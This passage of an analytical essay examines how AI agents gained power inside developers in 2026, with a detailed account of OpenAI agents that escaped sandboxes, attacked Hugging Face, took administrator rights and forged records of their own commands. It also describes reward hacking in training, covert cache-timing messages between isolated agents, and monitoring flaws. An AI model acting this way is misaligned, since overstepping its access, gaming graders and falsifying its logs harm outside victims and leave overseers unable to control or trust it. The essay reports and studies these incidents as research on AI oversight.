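A model's bad judgement could also affect more research than a person's. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI researchers herd around popular ideas and explore too little. A human researcher who gives up on ideas too early affects her own projects and perhaps her team's, but a model with the same habit could affect most of a company's research if it runs there as thousands of agents.

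### Cotra and Narayanan on handing over authority

In April 2025, the month the essay appeared, *Asterisk* magazine published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. They discussed what it would mean for people to hand authority to AI, and each described evidence that would matter.

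Cotra imagined a world in which people are "CEOs on paper" but have to let AI make all the decisions because every competing company does the same. Competition would leave them with formal authority but no real authority. To her surprise, Narayanan answered that we are "definitely headed for that world", though he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which companies must use to stay competitive, though nobody thinks of this as a loss of control. He expected people's jobs to shift to whatever AI can't yet do. He thought the change would take decades and that it was too early to reason about companies run entirely by AI.

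The comparison to the internet seems to miss Cotra's worry. A company can depend on the internet completely and still choose its own strategy, because the internet doesn't recommend one. Deferring to an AI system's choice of strategy is a different kind of dependence. Narayanan's point about jobs is a better answer, because a chief executive who no longer chooses suppliers might spend more time deciding what the company is for. But that answer holds only if people always do something important better than AI, and have time to do it properly.

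Cotra and Narayanan disagreed largely about where the change would happen first. Cotra compared this to the difference between "all" and "some" in logic. She said it may take decades before AI does all jobs, because the most cautious hospitals and law firms will be slow, but she was asking where the first explosive consequences might come from. Her main worry was that AI companies would apply AI almost entirely to AI research, and the rest of the world might see little until a much more capable system came out. Narayanan replied that whatever happens inside AI companies, he expects the effects on everyone else to be gradual.

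She then proposed a test in which outsiders could see into the AI companies and found that people were rapidly coming to defer to AI systems across very broad areas, and that the systems had reached the level of a team lead, made purchasing decisions and moved significant amounts of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. The concession was generous, since he had just said that effects elsewhere would be gradual no matter what happened inside AI companies. He presumably thought such evidence was unlikely to appear.

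The 2026 figures meet part of the test. The change at Anthropic was rapid, and it was broad within research and engineering if more than 90% of that work involves AI as a collaborator or leader. But an agent that leads a task under supervision isn't a team lead, and the index doesn't cover purchasing or moving money. It also doesn't show that supervisors defer to Claude, because it doesn't record how often they accepted Claude's choices without understanding them. Narayanan needn't change his mind yet on this evidence, though he would have reason to want the missing figures.

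### Who can see how much authority an AI has

When the engineer asked her agent to find the best setting, she knowingly authorised it to plan and run experiments. It didn't trick her or exceed its permissions, so she had granted it the power to make that kind of decision. But she hadn't settled how much power she was granting, because that depended on how closely she would read the page on Wednesday, which she hadn't decided when she went home on Tuesday.

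She knows better than anyone how closely she read the page, but even she can't know what it left out. Her company could check its logs for how often staff change an agent's recommendation, but that rate would be hard to interpret, because staff who accept 98% of recommendations may have excellent agents or may have stopped reading. It would be better to plant mistakes. Clinton's team at Anthropic already tests its AI reviewers by trying to slip malicious changes past them. A company could test its human supervisors the same way, using poor recommendations that it would withdraw before they did any damage. If staff caught 20 out of 100, E would be roughly 0.2 for mistakes of that kind.

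Outsiders can't do any of this alone, but several researchers have proposed figures that developers could publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests reporting whether models usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking, among other things, how researchers divide their time. If researchers spent the same number of hours on review while the agents' output tripled, outsiders could reasonably infer that the agents had gained real authority.

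Companies have so far offered thinner evidence than this. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. Staff surveys are a sensible way to assess usefulness, but people who rely on a tool may misjudge how much they defer to it.

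METR's autumn review had much better access, but the public saw little of what METR saw. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions, so METR warned readers that they would have to trust its judgement more than usual. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That argument is reasonable for the causes, but it applies much less to a figure such as the share of planted mistakes that supervisors catch, which would not help a competitor train a model.

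Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators from several organisations within the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to an employee's. They could then watch supervisors work and ask why they approved what they did. They would have to repeat this fairly often, because the agents' real authority could change even if their permissions stayed the same. If Anthropic doubled its 30,000 agents and hired nobody, the average supervisor would have half as much time for each one, and the agents' real authority would probably grow.

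## Power that AI systems gained without being given it

In 2026 AI systems gained power not only through a busy supervisor's approval but also more directly, by reaching computers, accounts and private data that nobody had meant them to reach. These incidents are a hard test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can withhold power from capable systems, because in several cases people were trying to withhold it.

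The incidents don't all count equally against the claim. If an agent misuses access that a company gave it, the company could have given it less, and if an engineer leaves a route to the internet open by mistake, she could have closed it. An incident counts more against the claim if an AI system gets past a barrier that its developer built and relied on.

### What people had granted in each case

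OpenAI's model for very long tasks, whose internal use the company paused and later resumed, posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although its instructions prohibited this. In cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In both cases, the systems used access that someone had given them.

Narayanan and Kapoor can explain these cases fairly easily, since narrower access would have prevented them. But the cases show that an instruction achieves little by itself, because it limits a system's granted power and not its effective power, which covers whatever the system is able to do. Although OpenAI had told the model not to post to GitHub, the model still could, so posting was part of its effective power but not its granted power.

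Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The company had left access open by mistake, and a correct configuration would presumably have prevented all three breaches. However, the breaches also depended on the models' hacking ability, since a model that was bad at hacking could not have exploited the same access.

In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. This is evidence that the agents looked for a way in, but not that they gained any power. The case resembles the GitHub one if their runs came with web access, but it is more serious if the agents first had to escape from a closed environment.

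The clearest case of a broken barrier is the July attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Even this attack began with access that OpenAI had granted.

### Notes in a software store

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the environment where the company trained and tested its agents. Each agent had its own container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with a command line. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a program for storing software packages that OpenAI ran on its own machines, instead of contacting the public internet. All the agents had the same credentials for Artifactory.

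On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own.

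The agents were supposed to be working alone, but their shared credentials for a software store let them store files, so they could talk to each other without exploiting any flaw. Like the permission to post on Slack at Anthropic, permission to use the store gave them more power than it seemed to.

Later steps did involve breaking in. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time. On 26 June agents made themselves administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

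On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the administrator accounts and took the service offline. On 6 July it brought up a rebuilt version without the shared credentials or the vulnerable routes, and on 7 July it resumed the evaluations. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

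### The attack on Hugging Face

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed much of what happened next. Cotra had asked Narayanan in 2025 what evidence from inside AI companies would change his mind. During their six days at OpenAI, the three received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the message board.

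The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to get a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Most of those that later joined the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company never meant to release this model, and only a few employees used it. The rest of the agents in the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

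By 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after Artifactory was rebuilt, agents had reached the public internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Late that evening, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

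The agents organised themselves. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Agents announced changes in advance so that others could object. One agent once allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when there were none. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

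On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose private files. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

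Many of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Damage and detection

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to several credentials and "a limited set of internal datasets", and found no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, copied four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level rights over one cluster of computers. They went from a single machine to control across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also changed code in a private repository and proposed merging the change into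 the main version, but nobody accepted it. Other victims included a user of an unnamed storage service and a customer of the cloud computing company Modal, whose rented machine the agents used as a base.

The agents had administrator access and could have deleted or altered far more than they did. They did little harm for intruders with that much access, mainly because they were looking for particular information and didn't find much of it.

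OpenAI didn't notice any of this while it was happening. An alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, led its staff to agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model, and they got back into Artifactory using material that earlier agents had left there. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public. Early that day, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

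### Why the agents did it

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first night and received full marks.

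Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI and most early press coverage described it as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. The investigators' explanation seems better, since an answer key is of little use to an agent that already has the flag and thinks the task has no legitimate solution. It is also more worrying, because a company can stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers offline, but it still has to check the agents' work.

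The investigators' conclusions have some weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

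Some agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found that an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones, since a successful forgery would be hard to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its monitors use a different record.

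The agents were trying to get a passing score, and more access seemed useful for that. Nothing in either report suggests that they sought power for its own sake. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway because it would help other agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to redesign a robot that steals paperclips long before anyone gives it serious responsibilities. But low-stakes work can weed out bad behaviour only if somebody sees it. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found agents that had cheated and been rewarded. One agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by studying how it behaved, but it broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it. The automatic grader gave it a good score, so training made similar behaviour more likely. The rate at which agents probed systems outside their task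 also rose during part of training.

### Many agents in one environment

An agent's environment includes the other agents it can reach. The formula P = f(C, E) describes one system in one environment, and OpenAI seems to have thought about its agents in much the same way. Each agent had its own container, which was supposed to be secure, but the message board let each one reach hundreds of others.

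Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time. For example, an agent could not observe what the scorer did after it submitted its answer, because its run ended at that point. So some agents that were nearly out of time left behind small programs to observe the scorer and report to the board. An agent that did this gained nothing and risked failing its own task.

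Suppose one agent can find a key but doesn't know which door it fits, and another knows about the door but has no key. Neither has the power to get in alone, but together they have it as soon as they can exchange messages. A developer that tests its agents one at a time and adds up what each can do will therefore underestimate what the group can do. This is probably the most important lesson of the incident for internal use, because AI companies increasingly run agents in large numbers.

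### Different models in the same setting

The incident can't show how much of the agents' power came from their capability, because OpenAI didn't run a weaker model in the same environment for comparison.

The UK AI Security Institute made such a comparison with a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. These two figures measure different things, and ten attempts is a small sample. But the models were assigned to attack the network, so the results reflect their ability rather than their willingness. They are fairly direct evidence that f(C, E) can grow while E stays the same.

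Power might also increase suddenly because a long attack requires success at every step. If each of the 32 steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing them all is p³², which is about 3% when p is 0.90 and 30% when p is 0.963. Real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent, but a model that is slightly more reliable at each step can still be many times more likely to finish. A developer that has watched several models fail partway may conclude that its network is safe, even though the next model needs only a small improvement to get through.

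In September The Next Web reported another comparison by the Institute, of attacks that nobody had asked the models to make. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on both how often a model tries to attack and how often its attempts succeed.

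Suppose both models tried in 40% of runs. Astra would then have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, so they would differ only in ability. If instead both succeeded in 80% of their attempts, Astra would have tried in 36.5% of runs and Sol in about 8%, so they would differ only in inclination. The two overall rates are compatible with either explanation, or with a mix of the two.

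The distinction between ability and inclination matters because power covers only ability. If Astra differs from Sol mainly in how often it tries the attack, the two may have equal power in this setting even though one is much more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's kind of control works if the environment makes the attack impossible for both models. Otherwise, how often the attack happens depends on each model's inclination to try it.

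The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence that inclination matters a great deal. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models are comparable in scale. This may partly reflect how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. But the research model's training had emphasised persistence and collaboration, the two traits that the message board rewarded most.

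OpenAI also tested how much a model's instructions matter. When it ran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that customers get, the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure could fall by more than 99%. These were preliminary experiments by a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe. If the result is right, the developer has considerable influence over how a model behaves. That influence is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor because different instructions make the model less likely to use a route to the internet but don't close the route.

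Another of OpenAI's findings fits the "AI as normal technology" view better. The more reasoning an agent was allowed to do, the more likely it was to join the message board. Developers decide how long their agents may work, so they can withhold this kind of power without changing the model or relying on it to behave well. The drawback is that developers want these agents for long, difficult tasks.

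### The case that containment failed

Several experts see the Hugging Face incident as a failure of containment, and think the talk of AI "going rogue" hides this. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, says, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist, says that people decided to switch off the safeguards, and that blaming the AI takes some of the pressure off the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape "a classic containment failure".

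Much of this now looks stronger than it did in July. OpenAI connected thousands of hacking agents to a shared service, Artifactory, that could reach the internet. It saw agents misuse the service in May and June, and it repaired the flaw it had found but kept the service. It wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning in a way that would have caught the attack. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Since July it has also removed Artifactory from the environment. It could have taken these measures in May without using a less capable model.

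M(E) is the most that anyone could have changed from the agents' position. On the containment reading, it included Hugging Face all along, and the models' actions revealed this but did not increase M(E). OpenAI can make M(E) smaller. On this reading, people therefore still determine how much power AI gets, though they sometimes do it badly.

But Woodward's remark goes too far. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out in the same article that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The agents were also instructed to use only the specified flaw. One can hold OpenAI responsible for poor containment without claiming that the agents followed their instructions.

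### The case that the models had changed

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years. In his view, models had only recently become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

This is the strongest case for the capability reading. Sandboxes with shared services and imperfect monitoring had not led to anything like this before. When the same kind of arrangement failed, the most obvious change was in the models. The sandbox's flaws don't fully explain the failure, because nearly all software has flaws. Some of the flaws the agents used were unknown to everyone, including the company that makes Artifactory. A careful engineer who listed everything the agents could reach would not have listed Hugging Face.

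The rebuilding of Artifactory also supports this reading. OpenAI knew by then that agents had broken in, and it had strong reasons to keep them out. It closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another in less than two days. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR he had not seen a language model act this autonomously in a cyber operation before.

The incident worried people who usually disagree about AI. Gary Marcus, a critic of exaggerated claims for AI, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that people "aren't wrong to be concerned". In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called it a major warning shot that might be the last one we get.

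A defender of the containment reading might reply that OpenAI should have used an air gap, meaning that the test machines have no connection to the outside world. Saxe thinks it probably should have. An air gap would work well for tests, but it is much harder to use with agents that do a company's real work, because they need to install software, read shared code, and send changes to other people's programs. So even if the containment reading is right about July, developers may not be able to use an air gap where they most want to use their systems.

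The two readings are compatible. The agents' power depended on both the models and the environment, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the attack. If OpenAI had used a better sandbox or a weaker model, the attack probably wouldn't have happened. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can keep improving containment as fast as models improve, at a price companies will pay.

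### Alexander's objection and the missing reply

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a reason for pessimism about this a year before the incident, in the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He traced the two groups' biggest disagreement to recursive self-improvement. He and his colleagues expected it to begin within two to ten years and to lead to models so capable that any calculation of what AI "can't possibly do" would become irrelevant.

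This casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can block the step from capability to power. M(E) may well have a limit, but people have to estimate it by imagining what a very skilled attacker would try. If the attacker is much better than they can imagine, their estimate will be too low. OpenAI's estimate was too low in July, even for models that still failed at many tasks and misunderstood how they were being graded.

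The objection depends on a forecast about self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and nothing in the Hugging Face incident required superhuman ability. Some environments, such as that of a system controlling one traffic light, are also simple enough that people can estimate M(E) reliably. Alexander's point applies to complicated environments with many connections, such as a developer's research network.

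After the incident, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander objected to people describing AI capabilities as "magic". He recalled that sceptics in earlier debates had used the word for things that seemed absurd at the time, such as an AI company getting billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and that companies then did these things by ordinary means. The July attack fits this pattern, because the agents used exposed passwords, known types of software flaw, and a lot of persistence.

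In early September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important newsletter essays included pieces from July and August, but none whose title refers to the summer's incidents. They may have responded elsewhere. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay on the list, suggests one reply they could make. It compares a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

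OpenAI's experiments with its customer settings seem to support the title, since the same model behaved very differently with different software and instructions around it. But in the UK Institute's comparison, Astra and Sol behaved differently in the same setting, so at least part of the difference has to come from the models. This matters when an agent attacks something nobody asked it to attack, though perhaps not for misuse, which is what the essay's comparison is about.

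### How to test the containment reading

To test the claim that good containment works, its proponents have to identify in advance an environment that will contain the system. If an escape is the only evidence of bad containment, they can blame every escape on bad containment, so the claim can never be proved wrong and doesn't help a developer decide what to build.

A developer could publish a description of such an environment, including what agents inside it can and can't reach. It could then put each new model into an exact copy, surrounded by a simulated internet like the ones the UK Institute uses, and tell the model to escape. The escape rate should stay near zero as models improve if the containment reading is right, and rise at some point if the capability reading is right, even though the environment hasn't changed. The agents would also have to do some useful work there, because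 an environment too restricted for any work could be secure under either reading.

Telling the models to escape would test whether they can, regardless of whether they are inclined to. A second set of runs, with ordinary tasks and no such instruction, would show how often they try on their own. Some runs should include many agents at once, because a test of a single isolated agent would have missed most of what happened in July.

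The test would need to be large. If no agent escapes in 300 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running 20,000 agents could expect about 200 escapes. Lowering the upper limit to one expected escape among 20,000 agents would take about 60,000 runs without an escape. These figures also assume that the agents act independently, but in July the first agent to find a way out could tell the others.

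## What stands between internal power and serious harm

In September 2026 OpenAI ran something close to such a test. While it had paused training of its most capable models, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. They used these to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

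OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, but the next model may find others. A developer should probably assume that some agent will eventually hold power nobody granted it, in addition to the considerable power staff give agents on purpose. Whether this could lead to catastrophe depends on how much power a catastrophe requires and what other obstacles there are.

### How much power a catastrophe requires

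The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes AI systems gaining power from people losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. An agent that learns to run a company's machines, for example, can gain power without taking any from the engineers if they keep their own accounts.

This makes the July attack look less extreme. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over one of Hugging Face's clusters, but Hugging Face still locked them out. For humanity to lose its power radically and permanently, AI systems would have to be able, for years, to stop their developer, the power company, governments and armies from switching them off. No company is known to have given an internal system anything close to that much power.

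But much less power is enough to kill people. Suppose an escaped agent takes over some hospital computers to get more processing power for a coding task, and this delays test results by six hours. Patients may die even though nobody has been disempowered in Bales's sense.

To take over, a system also needs only enough power at the start to keep what it has and gain a little more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent would need sixty days of undisturbed work before nobody could dislodge it. If its developer has a 10% chance each day of noticing and stopping it, the agent has about a 0.2% chance of lasting that long, compared with about 55% if the daily chance is 1%.

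METR's Frontier Risk Report makes a similar distinction. It defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and distinguishes starting one from making it robust against security and monitoring. METR judged that the internal agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. That is worrying, but the developer can still stop such agents if it notices them in time.

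### Withdrawing access

OpenAI has taken access away from its own systems several times. In one case, it suspended and later restored internal use of its model for very long tasks. OpenAI explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their environment, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox.

The summer's withdrawals were much larger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then allowed code to run again through a more restricted route and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused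 reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models for eleven days. Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training environments over the summer.

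Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point to these pauses. OpenAI gave up a good deal during an intense race, even though people often argue that competition will prevent AI companies from giving up anything useful. It could have accepted a lower standard and kept going, but it did new security work that it says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

But the larger pauses followed incidents that somebody had already noticed, and in the most serious case the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These cases were found in a review that began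 after July, so OpenAI presumably missed many of them when they happened.

OpenAI has since tried to make sure work is paused sooner after a problem appears. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff traced misuse of the software store to a hacking evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

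Stopping a research job should now take very little time. In November OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can stop a job's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team forgot to build an off switch.

All this adds up to about an hour. In July the agents needed nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to control across several clusters, so an hour would have been soon enough to prevent most of the damage. But the hour begins only when the monitor flags something. METR and Redwood Research said publicly in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use. According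 to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

METR had found a comparable flaw at Anthropic in March. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that changing a single setting caused the company's system to misclassify internal agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. But an internal agent that reads and writes the company's code might have that knowledge, so the flaw's obscurity offers less protection against such an agent.

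OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. The company expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If so, a pause that switched off every model would stop most of that work. OpenAI could keep older, better-understood models running for security, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to have simpler systems oversee more capable ones, but it would have to plan for this before an emergency.

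Finally, a developer can withdraw only what it controls. Control Room can't stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, or an ordinary program that an agent left on a rented machine. Withdrawal therefore works much better against a system that is misbehaving inside the company than against one that has established itself elsewhere.

### Offline training and connected work

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can search and use as if they were online. The agents still have browsers and coding tools, but they can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact.

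This is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since it reduces what any model could do from that position, but it isn't perfect. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents testing the new defences managed to communicate between isolated tasks. Engadget explains one method, which used the cache, a small and very fast memory inside a processor. One agent changed what was in the cache, and another timed how long data took to load. A slow load could stand for 0 and a fast one for 1, so the two could exchange messages without a network connection. OpenAI responded partly by adding checks for collaboration to its monitoring.

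OpenAI's summary of the exercise, which The Tribune also quotes, was that agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing. That could still be true if there were a route that was difficult to use or that set off an alarm. This standard is reasonable if the monitors work and someone responds to them, but it means the offline world doesn't remove the need for withdrawal.

Some people in the industry had doubted that a company could do even this much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He also questioned whether the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. In September an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X that thousands of researchers build and alter the training environments, which need access to many resources.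 OpenAI avoided the problem Adler described by isolating the agents and leaving its staff connected. It was also not entirely alone, because Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before the announcement.

The restriction applies to training and most evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. At this stage, staff can connect a model to Slack, the company's code, its internal infrastructure and more of the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises, and says it then relies more on alignment, along with system-level protections and real-time monitoring.

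So containment is tightest before the model does any work for the company and loosens when the work begins. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't want safety to depend on a model's good behaviour, but OpenAI says it relies more on good behaviour at the stage where the model has the most power. One could still defend this as the gradual handover of responsibility that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since the model has to behave well offline before it gets a connection. OpenAI also says it will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget, it hasn't said what those improvements would look like.

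### One company in every role

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on market forces, liability and regulation to make people careful when they deploy AI for ordinary uses. Buyers, courts and regulators can each object to a bad system. But inside an AI developer, the same company builds the system, decides what it can access, uses it and judges whether it is safe.

Market forces still give a developer reason to prevent harm, but only when it bears the loss itself, such as when an agent wastes a week of training. If an agent breaks into another company, that company bears most of the loss, at least until someone finds out and sues.

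California has sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development above safety. These are allegations, and the case may take years. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to restrict their internal agents. Even so, liability works badly for the worst outcomes. A company that might cause a trillion dollars of damage can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid damage beyond that amount.

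Embedded assessments are meant to bring a second organisation inside the developer. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues define them as giving independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Most earlier evaluators tested a model through an external connection. Such tests can show what the model can do, but not which credentials it holds at a given time or whether anyone reads the alerts.

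Inspectors already work this way in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments of AI developers cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. They want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. If it refused to show evaluators something, it would have to tell them why.

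Developers can fairly object that evaluators will learn commercial secrets, sometimes by accident, and might later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing from American banking, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Developers can also object that a voluntary system exposes problems only at the companies that agree to it. Charnock and colleagues propose procedures to reduce the embarrassment but accept that some is unavoidable, because evaluations are meant to find problems.

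The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic has done more to carry this out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

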